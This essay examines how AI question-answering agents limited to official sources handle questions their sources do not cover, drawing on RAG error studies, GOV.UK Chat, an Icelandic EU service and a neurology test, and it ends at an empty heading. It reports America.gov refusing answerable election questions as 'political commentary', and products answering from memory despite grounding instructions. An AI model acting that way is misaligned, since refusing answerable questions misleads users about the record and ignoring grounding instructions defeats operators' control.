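# What an AI agent limited to official sources should do when those sources do not answer

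## What does it mean for an agent's official sources to be silent?

A source-restricted AI agent is a question-answering system, built on a language model, that may use only sources its operator has approved. A government department might limit its agent to the department's guidance, and an employer might limit one to the staff handbook. The approved sources are usually authoritative, meaning that their publisher, such as a regulator or the owner of a policy, has the standing to settle a question. The agent's allowlist is the list of sources or web domains it may use, and its corpus is all the documents it may read under that list.

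Some questions have no answer in an agent's official sources. Suppose a fire authority publishes rules on batteries that store electricity for homes, and an operator builds an agent that may read only those rules. A resident asks the agent whether she may put a battery on her enclosed balcony. The rules cover garages, lofts and bedrooms but don't mention balconies.

An agent's official sources are silent when the agent finds nothing in them that answers the question. This can happen because the rules do not address the question or because the search missed a rule that does.

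### From question to cited answer

Most such agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline modelled on the ones that companies run. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the system also converts it into numbers and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest. Another model ranks these passages by relevance, and a language model uses the top few to write the answer. Most public-facing products add links or citations to it.

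For the resident's question, this process would fetch the passages on batteries in garages, lofts and bedrooms, and the model would write its reply with those passages in its context.

Other agents have no index of their own and search the web within a list of permitted domains. The model writes the queries, reads the results and may search again. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Each citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, which is enough for a reader to start checking. OpenAI's *Web search* also describes a complete list of the pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. When the sources are silent, the complete list is more useful than the citations because it also includes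 pages where the agent found nothing it could use.

### Enforced and advisory allowlists

An allowlist is enforced if software blocks all other sources, and advisory if the prompt only asks the model to keep to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer enforced allowlists. The operator enters the permitted domains in a settings field (OpenAI accepts up to 100), and the search tool returns results only from those domains. The filter runs outside the model, so the model's output cannot override it. OpenAI also controls access to search through the agent's settings. If the operator leaves out the search tool, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on.

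An advisory list constrains a model much less. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, using an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The prompt named a set of trusted domains and asked the model to prefer them. The model answered 287 questions with the list in the prompt and again without it. The list raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to 21%, which still left about four in five outside it. The test covered only one model, and the prompt asked for a preference rather than forbidding other sources, so a stricter instruction might do better. An operator who has promised users "official sources only" would still be unwise to rely on a prompt to keep that promise.

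Enforcing the limit can also cause problems. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an operator can limit search to one section of a website, but the separate tool that opens whole pages matches only on the domain, and a list entry that includes a path never matches there. If the operator allows only the "rules" section of the fire authority's site, the agent could find the battery rules in a search but be unable to open them with that tool.

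An operator can also make the opposite mistake, believing that an enforced list of sources is narrower than it is. Wong (2025), in *Generative answers node "Search only selected sources" still uses unselected sources*, described an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Wong had set one step of the agent to search a single Excel file, but the replies still drew on a SharePoint site attached elsewhere in the agent. A moderator on Microsoft's forum answered that this was by design, because sources attached to the whole agent always stay in scope.

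### What the model already knows

Even a perfect filter controls only what the search returns. A language model also has parametric knowledge, which it recalls from training rather than reads in the retrieved documents. An operator cannot simply remove this knowledge, because the model relies on the same training to understand the documents and write about them.

The simplest way for a model's own knowledge to enter an answer is for the model not to search. Anthropic says its Claude models answer directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or basic science, and search when the information may have changed. OpenAI's models can also choose whether to search. If the resident asked whether heat harms a battery, she might well get a correct answer without the model using any official source.

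A model can also answer from memory when the retrieved passages lack the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial RAG products given the same 1,000 documents. The test included 18 questions whose answers the researchers had confirmed were absent, and they put each one to every product three times. The product from CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' own company, answered in 16.7% of these trials. OpenAI's answered in 22.2% and Google's, running Gemini 3 Flash, in 98.1%, although the prompt had told both to rely on the documents and had given them wording for declining. With only 18 questions, the gap between the two lower rates could be chance.

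Of the Google product's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct, even though the documents could not have supplied them. An ordinary accuracy test would have scored them as successes, but do Rosario and colleagues call any answer without support from the documents a grounding violation, whether or not it is true. They call the usual mechanism parametric leakage.

A model's outside knowledge can enter an answer as a method as well as a fact. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not give. The system combined figures for an acquisition, financing, investment and restructuring to get $85 million. Even if every figure came from the documents, the method came from the model's general knowledge of finance.

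Parametric knowledge also influences what an agent searches for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of search agents' queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. An agent that learned in training to associate home batteries with garages may search for garages and interpret the rules with garages in mind.

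Some products have a setting meant to restrict an agent to specified sources. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft advises operators to do this by turning off "Use general knowledge". In an undated support note, Microsoft responded to a customer who had turned the setting off but whose agent kept mixing general knowledge into its answers, and acknowledged that the setting "may not be functioning as intended".

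### Seven causes of silence

A search can return results even when the sources are silent. Anthropic's web search tool returns an empty list when nothing matches. But a semantic index always returns its closest passages, even if the answer lies outside the index, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. The balcony question therefore brings back several passages about home batteries, all on topic, but none answers it. A person or a program still has to judge whether the passages are sufficient context, meaning enough information to support a definite answer. Even a correct judgment that they are insufficient doesn't explain why the answer is missing.

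There are at least seven possible reasons. The examples below change the facts of the balcony case to fit each one.

- The authority never addressed the matter. The people who drafted the battery rules had houses in mind and did not think of balconies.
- A text is planned but unpublished. The authority has announced a chapter on balconies for next spring.
- A text exists but is paywalled or withdrawn. A technical standard deals with balconies, and the standards body sells it by the copy.
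- Retrieval missed it. One clause bars batteries from "glazed loggias", and a search for "balcony" does not bring it up.
- The text is out of date. The corpus holds an old edition of the rules, and the authority added balconies in the new one.
- The authority has said it has no answer. Its website states that it will take no position on balconies until it has finished fire tests.
- The operator has blocked the topic. A filter turns away every question about installing batteries, because the operator fears liability.

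Retrieval failures are easy to mistake for gaps in the rules. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to "the country" without naming it, so the retriever ranked it too low to fetch. In another case, the retriever found the passage that gave a defendant's prison term, but the re-ordering step dropped it. The system replied that the context it received did not mention the term. That was true, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the court records did not mention the term either.

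Sometimes sources seem silent because the agent never asked for the evidence it needed. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates this problem from cases where the retriever cannot reach the evidence. In its experiment, the agent received a running list of the sub-questions it had yet to resolve, while the documents and the retriever stayed the same. On a test set of multi-step questions, failures from missing evidence fell by more than a quarter, from 382 to 234 with one retriever and from 383 to 274 with another. However, the agent also became more prone to treat a sub-question as settled too early, and it abstained more often.

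Researchers have given less attention to real gaps in the corpus. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers about RAG failures, describes these gaps as widespread in working systems but nearly absent from benchmarks, most of which assume that the corpus contains the answer. A good benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would handle the balcony question.

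A corpus that was once complete can develop gaps as it ages. The Icelandic service also had a curated archive, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013 and nobody had updated since. In 2026 Einarsson and colleagues asked it about a forthcoming referendum on reopening talks with the European Union, and many of their questions concerned developments after the archive was written. An operator can also create gaps by accident. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the UK government's record of its own chatbot, describes privacy filters that keep whole documents out of the index.

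### Why the cause matters

The cause of the silence determines what the agent can truthfully tell the resident and whether more searching would help. If the rules contain a clause on glazed loggias, "the rules do not cover balconies" is false, and refusing to answer would be over-abstention, which means declining when the sources do support an answer. A second search in different words would find the clause. If the drafters never thought of balconies, rewording the search will not turn up a rule.

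The resident's installer can still buy a paywalled standard, whereas a withdrawn one may no longer carry any authority. An announced but unpublished chapter gives the resident a reason to wait. If the authority has declared that it has no position, the agent can cite that official statement, even though it doesn't answer the question. If the operator has blocked the topic, the resident might be able to settle the matter in minutes by phoning the fire authority.

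Engineers face a similar problem. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes failures to retrieve a passage, failures to pass it to the model, and failures by the model to use it, and argues that a single accuracy score does not show which repair a system needs. *Re:CAP* (2026) notes that the cause can be hard to find because large private collections usually have no record of which documents bear on which question, and the final answer alone does not show whether the retriever or the model was at fault.

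A short rulebook is easier to search completely. An agent could read all of the fire authority's battery rules, check for "balcony", "loggia" and "veranda", and be fairly sure that it had missed nothing. But it could not tell from the rules whether the authority is drafting a balcony chapter or has issued a newer edition that the operator forgot to load. In many cases the agent can establish by itself only that it found no answer in the documents it searched.

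It then has four possible responses. It can abstain, which means declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, places outright refusal at one end of a spectrum that also includes partial refusals. The agent can also give a flagged answer, which sets out the rules for garages, lofts and bedrooms, marks anything the agent has inferred from them, and states that a rule on balconies is missing. It can reason by analogy, working out whether an enclosed balcony is more like a bedroom or a garage in the respects that matter for fire, and applying the corresponding rule. Or it can escalate, passing the question to a person or body with authority to settle it, in this case the fire authority.

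## What does a restriction to official sources gain, and what does it cost?

An operator who limits an agent to official sources expects its answers to be more trustworthy and accepts that there will be fewer. The number of answers depends mainly on source coverage, the share of users' questions that the sources answer. It also depends on the agent's answer rate, the share of questions it chooses to answer, which can exceed source coverage if the agent fills gaps from memory or fall below it if the agent declines too readily.

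Two recent studies asked a system the same questions with and without a restriction on its sources. In the Icelandic study, the restricted version left about half the questions unanswered. In the neurology study, restricted search gave more correct answers than open search. Much of the difference between the two results comes from source coverage, because the neurologists tested only questions that the permitted sites could answer.

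### An archive compared with the open web

In the Icelandic study, conducted between May and July 2026, Einarsson and colleagues tested Evrópuvefur, the University of Iceland's EU information service, shortly before its relaunch ahead of the referendum on 29 August. The state helps fund the service but does not control its answers, and it is of little use to voters who doubt its neutrality.

The service had no users yet to supply questions, so the researchers took speeches, media reports and fact-checked claims from a project that tracks the referendum debate, grouped them by theme, and had a language model write questions from them. After removing near-duplicates, they had 287. Some asked about policy or common misconceptions, and others about history, the arguments of each camp, or countries such as Norway.

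A Gemini model then answered every question twice. For one answer, it received articles from the service's archive of about 670 expert-written texts on EU matters, with instructions to say so if the articles did not contain enough information. For the other, it searched the open web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs and partisan sites.

Five reviewers scored 449 of the 574 answers against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer addressed the question and whether it was factually accurate. They also flagged any cited source they judged unfit.

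The web answer addressed the question in 91.5% of the reviews, and the archive answer did in 48.5%. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 of the questions. For 82 of these, only the web answer addressed the question, and for 8 only the archive answer did.

Of the archive version's answers that did not address the question, 87% carried a stock disclaimer that Evrópuvefur's material did not contain enough information. The same wording appeared in 70% of all archive answers and in about 1% of web answers. Only about half of the archive answers failed to address the question, so many that carried the disclaimer must still have contained enough to satisfy a reviewer.

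Reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the web answers, compared with 6% of the archive answers. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In their comments, reviewers most often objected that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the model had cited a second-hand report when the original was available.

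These two percentages measure different things. The reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag an archive article only as outdated, because the researchers assumed it was trustworthy. The 35% is still informative by itself, although one weak source was enough to put an answer in that group. The average web answer cited nearly six sources, and the reviewers flagged about one source in ten.

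A reader would have had trouble spotting the web answers that had a flagged source. They addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), and the reviewers found no significant difference in how well the answers read. The reviewers judged fewer of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits (47% against 81%), but they knew the subject and were examining each source, which most users of a public chatbot will not do.

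### Comparing only the answered questions

A reply that declines to answer the question will automatically fail several quality criteria, since it can hardly be complete and publishable. Einarsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only reviews in which the answer had addressed the question.

| Share of reviews in which the answer was | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
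|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71% | 81% | 89% | 85% |
| Well written in Icelandic | 85% | 79% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% | 87% | 72% |

The web's lead disappeared, and the remaining difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance. The archive was clearly ahead on publishability, language and the relevance of its sources (78% against 65% for the web).

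At these rates, out of 100 questions, the archive would give about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones, and it would fail to address the rest, usually with a disclaimer. Web search would give about 78 accurate answers and 14 inaccurate ones. The restriction would therefore prevent about nine inaccurate answers but lose about 35 accurate ones. That seems like too great a loss for general questions about the EU. It could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, as it might for a resident who wants to know whether a battery is safe on her balcony.

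The estimate is rough because the archive and the web answered different questions. The archive may have done well partly because the questions it covered were easier. Einarsson and colleagues call their own answered-only comparison exploratory for a similar reason.

The study has other limits. The reviewers were five social science students chosen for their knowledge of European affairs. They could see which answers came from the archive, and they reviewed more of those (262) than of the web answers (187). Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, so most of the source flags are one person's opinion. When several reviewers judged the same answer, they agreed on whether it was publishable just 63% of the time.

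The archive was also unusually weak for the purpose, since its newest article dated from 2013. But age cannot explain all of its gaps, because it did not address 55% of the questions about historical context, where age should matter least. Its small size probably mattered too. A larger and better-maintained archive should leave fewer questions unanswered, and Einarsson and colleagues recommend expanding the archive rather than letting the model rely on other material.

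They also suggest letting web search use the archive. They had left Evrópuvefur off the web prompt's list of preferred sites to test the other sources, and reviewers then noticed several answers that cited a weaker page although a good Evrópuvefur article existed. A service that can use both would keep the web's reach and cite vetted articles where it has them. But it could no longer promise that every answer came from vetted material, so the option is of little help to an operator who has made that promise.

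### From an advisory list to an enforced one

The web prompt in the Icelandic study included an advisory list of trusted domains, but the reviewers' flags suggest that the list did not keep weak sources out. In the experiment described in the previous section, adding this list to the prompt raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to only 21%.

An enforced list would bring the share of citations from listed domains to 100%. It would also have removed the pages behind 79% of the model's citations, which came from other domains even though the prompt asked for listed ones. The model might have found good substitutes on the listed sites. If it had not, more of its answers would have looked like the archive's, with a disclaimer instead of the web answer's claim and citation.

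A filter would also remove many sound pages. Einarsson and colleagues point out that a page can be trustworthy even if its domain is not on the list. Reviewers in the main study objected to about a tenth of the web sources, while four-fifths of those in the experiment fell outside the list. The two runs cited different mixes of sites, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

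An omission from a source list can matter more once software enforces the list. This list named many EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistics offices and foreign governments, but few Icelandic news outlets. It left out RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The list was only advisory, so the omission did little harm, and the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. An enforced version would have cut those citations to zero. Before enforcing an advisory list, an operator should check which good sources the model has been finding outside it.

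### When the permitted sites hold the answers

The neurology study, *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025), shows what a restriction can do when the sources cover the questions. It used 130 questions based on the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines. Half were factual, and half described a patient and required the model to apply the guidelines.

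The researchers put the questions to three models from Perplexity, a company whose AI products use web search to answer questions. Each model answered every question four times searching the whole web and four times searching only two domains, the academy's site and its journals' site. The researchers also tested OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians that draws on medical literature. Two neurologists rated all 3,640 answers without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

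| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two domains only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

A general search product with a two-line allowlist did at least as well as OpenEvidence, a specialised product that got 82% right. Answers also varied less between attempts when search was restricted.

The weakest model, Sonar, gained the most. When it cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site or a blog, its odds of a higher rating were half as high. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the type of source made no significant difference. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit most from not having to sort good pages from bad. Today's models are much stronger than those tested in March 2025, so the gain in accuracy may now be smaller. The restriction also did more to turn incomplete answers into correct ones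 than to prevent plainly wrong answers. It cut Sonar's rate of plainly wrong answers by about a third and hardly changed the rate for the other two models.

But the study could not show the drawbacks of the restriction, because the researchers wrote every question from the academy's published guidelines and allowed the sites where it publishes them. If a clinician had asked about a rare disease with no academy guideline, the restricted models might have declined to answer, answered from memory, or misapplied a guideline for another disease.

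The Icelandic and neurology results are therefore compatible. Official sources improve answers to the questions they cover, at least for weaker models, but restricting an agent to them does harm on the questions they don't cover. An operator deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile needs a sample of real user questions, because a test set written from the official documents will not reveal that harm.

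### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, shows how a large public service handles questions that its sources do not cover. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, released it to all users of the GOV.UK app in 2026. The service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the website has 80,000 pages of guidance and that more than 7,800 people asked the assistant over 15,000 questions in the first weeks after a quiet release in March. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official description, tells users that the assistant answers only from GOV.UK guidance and links to the pages it used so that they can check its answers.

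Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of the developers' two earlier pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% at the latest, under a strict standard by which an answer to only part of a question often counted as inaccurate.

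The assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, about four in five in-scope questions get a fully accurate reply. This is a far better result than the Icelandic archive's, but the 88% excludes questions beyond the scope of government guidance, which the assistant declines by design, so it is a poor measure of source coverage. The Icelandic figure covered every question in the set, including those the archive could not have answered.

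The pilots also had no version with open web search, so they cannot show what the restriction itself gained. The Government Digital Service reports that its assistant outscored widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures for the comparison.

In the web pilot, some users worded their questions in ways that the assistant could not answer with confidence, and some received no answer at all. The developers responded by having the assistant ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. This is a simple remedy for cases where the guidance contains the answer and the user only has to supply a missing detail. For example, someone who asks "can I get help with childcare?" might need to give the child's age before the assistant can find the right scheme.

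According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a language model classifies a user's message as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question to answer from the guidance, then picks a response strategy from a fixed set. This is partly meant to give people a constructive way forward even when the assistant cannot do what they ask.

If GOV.UK has no complete answer, the assistant gives a "partial" one, which directs the user to the most relevant guidance available. The developers have ruled out answering from general knowledge. They believe that when guidance is limited, a partial response that states the limitation, or no response, is better than a misleading one.

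Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal details, but the assistant still cannot connect users to one. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to pass users to the right department's support staff within the same conversation. Until that is available, people whose questions depend on their own records have to find the right office themselves.

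The corpus also leaves out official material that would answer some questions. Ross Martin, a British publisher of tax guidance for accountants, warns that the assistant does not use the manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority. The manuals explain in detail how HMRC interprets tax law, and HMRC publishes most of their content. Ross Martin thinks the assistant is unlikely to be useful beyond basic tax questions without them.

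There may be good reasons to leave the manuals out of the assistant's corpus, since HMRC writes them for its own staff and a member of the public could easily misread them. But without them, "GOV.UK guidance does not cover this" can be true of the corpus even when HMRC has published a position on that exact point. A self-employed plumber, unlike a tax adviser, probably wouldn't know to look in the manuals, so a partial answer that mentioned them would help him more than one limited to the corpus.

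### When the sources have the answer and the agent declines

An agent can also decline a question that its official sources answer. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models. Gounder (2026) noted in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the site promised "simple answers only from official government sources".

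Reporters soon found that these sources contradicted President Trump. Weissert and two Associated Press colleagues asked the chatbot about the 2020 election for *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026). It replied that official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. The replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked again about the election, the chatbot said it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges.

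The next morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election, and it replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). Some of her Axios colleagues asked the same question that day, and it told them Biden had won. Sometimes the response also depended on whether the question was about what federal sources said or simply about who won. By the time her article appeared later that day, the chatbot was answering her questions again.

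Missing sources cannot explain the refusals, because the chatbot had answered the question from federal material the day before and was still answering it for some users while refusing others. It also did not avoid every politically awkward subject. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that, on the day of the refusals, the chatbot used official price data to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever.

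It is less clear why the refusals began. The administration may have changed the chatbot's instructions to protect the president from embarrassment, and the timing makes that easy to suspect. But David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. The question might be borderline too political for the model, so whether it answers varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the question differently, or some users might have received stored replies, which the site can reuse for up to two hours. The agency that Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails did not immediately respond, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

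Whatever the cause, the refusal misinformed users about the sources. The winner of a presidential election is a matter of official record, and calling it "political commentary" suggests that the government has no factual answer. If an operator blocks elections as a topic, the agent can say that it does not answer questions about elections and that official results are available elsewhere. That would be honest and would let the user find the answer in a minute or two.

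### When the official source is wrong

An agent that reports its official sources faithfully can also mislead people if those sources are unreliable. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other health topics, and it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cited agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary.

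One of those agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had already changed a page on its website in November 2025 to suggest that vaccines and autism might be linked. Researchers objected that the page misrepresented the science, according to NPR's *Researchers say a CDC website change misrepresents vaccine science* (2025). The page kept its heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk. The Atlanta Voice reported that, according to the footnote, the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee.

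An agent limited to CDC pages could not have corrected this. It could have quoted the page accurately, with a working link, and passed every test of whether its answer matched its sources. The page's heading stated the scientific consensus, but the text beneath it cast doubt on that consensus.

The CDC case suggests that the value of a restriction to official sources depends on the kind of question. For eligibility, deadlines, fees and rules, the restriction leads the agent to the text that decides the matter. A health agency can settle who is eligible for a free vaccine, and a fire authority can settle whether its rules allow a battery on a balcony, because the rules are whatever the authority has validly adopted. Neither can settle by decree whether the vaccine causes autism or whether the battery will catch fire. On scientific and historical questions, official sources are only as reliable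 as the evidence and the people behind them, and the restriction removes the independent sources that might expose a mistake.

### Who controls the list

The main political objection to approved lists is that they give editorial power to whoever maintains them. Einarsson and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. They write that limiting a public service to approved sources makes it more reliable, but puts a public body in an uncomfortable role and conflicts with open access to information. They also doubt whether AI providers should judge which sources deserve trust.

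The objection is stronger for a chatbot than for a library or a search engine, because a chatbot's user sees one answer and perhaps a few links, with no sign of what the list of official sources excluded. Someone who dislikes a library's selection can see the shelves and go elsewhere. If a government operates the chatbot, the list can also keep out the government's critics without anyone having to censor them.

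But an agent without a list also favours some sources over others. Across all 287 web answers in the main Icelandic study, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, and its citations of Icelandic news skewed towards outlets with right-leaning audiences. In the prompt experiment, run a few days apart with the same model and questions but a different citation format, the skew disappeared and the model cited RÚV regularly. Nobody had decided that the service should ignore RÚV, so nobody could have been asked to justify it.

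Outsiders can also exploit open search. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of the responses tested. The network publishes millions of articles a year that few people read. Later research attributed such citations mostly to a shortage of reliable coverage of niche subjects, a common problem in a language with about 370,000 speakers. An approved list protects against such manipulation, so abandoning lists would give some editorial power to people with worse motives than a university or a ministry.

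Einarsson and colleagues discuss several ways to limit the power of whoever keeps the list. The simplest is disclosure, which means showing readers the sources behind an answer and the reasons for using them. This takes little effort and lets readers check a claim. But readers can't tell from citations alone what the list left out, so an operator should also publish the list. Even a published list would not have explained America.gov's refusals, because the problem was how the chatbot treated certain questions. A public, dated record of changes to blocked topics and instructions would have shown whether someone had altered them during the launch.

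Under independent labelling, experts outside the institution that answers the questions would rate the sources. No single body could then veto a source, and a service could show a low rating next to a citation instead of hiding the page. But people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy. The Icelandic list omitted RÚV even though it came from an independent fact-checking project. It included the European Movement's Irish site, while one of the reviewers flagged an article as not neutral because the European Movement had published it.

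Labels for whole websites can also be too crude. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, drew eight flags, but every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public, not the site's own reporting. One reviewer rejected a source when an answer used it to establish facts, then accepted it in another answer as evidence of what people were saying in the debate. A useful label would have to reflect the type of article and the claim it supports, which takes much more work than rating a domain.

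The remaining option is to let users choose, before asking a question, which domains or kinds of source the agent may use. Einarsson and colleagues note that few mainstream systems offer this. The option is appealing because, in the neurology test, two well-chosen domains were enough to improve a general search product. But neurologists chose those domains, and they knew where to find the guidelines. Many people consult a public service because they don't know which sources to trust, and some of the others would choose sources that share their opinions. A ministry would also find it hard to vouch for an answer drawn from sources the user had picked.

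For an agent that answers questions about an authority's own rules, disclosure seems the most practical of these remedies. The authority's texts must be on the list anyway, which leaves less for an independent rater or a user to decide, and the public most needs to know which texts the operator has left out and which topics it has blocked. On contested questions of fact, outside ratings would add more, because the authority may be a party to the dispute. There is little evidence for any of this yet. Einarsson and colleagues say they have argued for their remedies but not tested them, and they propose a study of whether such signals change how much users trust an answer and how often they check it.

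## When is the silence of an official source itself evidence?

Even when an operator publishes its full list of sources, users still have to interpret a search that finds nothing. The resident who learns that the fire authority's rules do not mention balconies may conclude that she is free to put a battery on hers. Such reasoning is often sound. If a railway timetable shows no train at three in the morning, passengers can reasonably conclude that none runs then.

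Historians call this the argument from silence, in which a reader concludes that something did not happen or does not exist because a source does not mention it. The argument works only if the source would probably have mentioned it had it been true. Logic textbooks have long treated drawing conclusions from missing evidence as a fallacy, although scientists routinely do it, as Oaksford and Bayindir note. Whether the resident is making a mistake depends on how the authority writes its rules and how well the agent searches them.

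### How historians test a silence

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse vanishes from its stable at night. Sherlock Holmes notices that nobody has mentioned the dog barking, and infers that the thief was someone the dog knew. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, points out that Holmes assumed the dog was awake and had not been drugged, and that the witnesses would have heard it bark. Watson and the police inspector question none of these assumptions, and Duncan thinks this is because they trust Holmes as an expert. Users may trust a chatbot on a government website in the same way. If it says there is no rule on balconies, few users will ask how it searched.

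In 1966 John Lange drew a stricter test from historians' handbooks, which Duncan summarises. The document must survive and must not mention the event. Its author must have intended to list every event of that kind and could not have overlooked this one. The battery rules' silence about balconies would meet this test if the drafters had set out to list every part of a home and could not have forgotten balconies. But drafters who had houses in mind could easily have forgotten them. Lange thought even a good argument from silence was only suggestive, and he hoped a historian and a probability theorist would work out together how to measure its strength.

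In 2014, the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a way to estimate how likely historians are to have a record of an event if it happened. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out the three questions McGrew asks. If the event happened, how likely was the author to notice it? If he noticed it, how likely was he to record it? And if he recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate.

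The product shrinks quickly. Suppose a historian starts out thinking an event is as likely to have happened as not. If each answer is 0.9, silence raises the probability that it did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each answer is 0.67, that probability stays below 0.6.

An argument from silence fails if any one of its steps is weak, such as the assumption that a writer would have recorded what he knew. Pliny the Younger's surviving letters describe the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 in detail but do not mention the destruction of Pompeii, though he almost certainly knew of it.

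Milstead's main example involves two authors. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions that he did. We therefore have to ask McGrew's three questions about both Papias and Eusebius. If all six answers have a probability of 0.95, the silence is about as strong as evidence as it would be with three answers of 0.9. If all six are 0.6, it raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

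When an agent reads one body's summary of another body's rules, a topic missing from the summary is only weak evidence that the other body has no position on it. If GOV.UK Chat finds nothing on an unusual expense, for example, the tax authority may still have a position, because whoever wrote the general guidance may have left the point out to keep the page short.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

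The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) takes its title from an everyday version of the argument. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg gives a case where it works: if you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. He also describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, because he thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but news outlets had given the decline little attention.

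*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for reasoning from silence to be reliable. A source must cover the subject, its coverage must be reliable, and enough time must have passed for news to come out. The person drawing the inference must have heard nothing, and must be in a position where the news would have reached them.

For the balcony question, there is a fire authority and the agent has found nothing, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The authority may not regulate home batteries thoroughly, or it may not have had time to respond since people began putting them on balconies. It may also have published a rule that the agent never saw, because the operator didn't load it or the search missed it.

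*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) adds that the reasoning fails for obscure subjects and fine details. Suppose a video claims that scientists have changed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a range of 2.5–4 degrees to one of 2.45–3.98. The lack of news coverage would not give a viewer grounds to dismiss the claim, since no newspaper would report so small a change.

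Levy is writing about news, and a rulebook can go into much finer detail. An omission is stronger evidence when the question is no more specific than those that particular rulebook usually covers. The omission of balconies from battery rules is fairly strong evidence if the rules deal separately with garages, lofts, bedrooms, cellars, sheds and stairwells, but very weak evidence if they are two pages of general advice.

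Levy also notes that people can be wrong about whether they have good coverage, and that they may not be able to tell from their own experience. An agent has the same problem, so someone other than the agent has to check the corpus and the search.

### The balcony question in numbers

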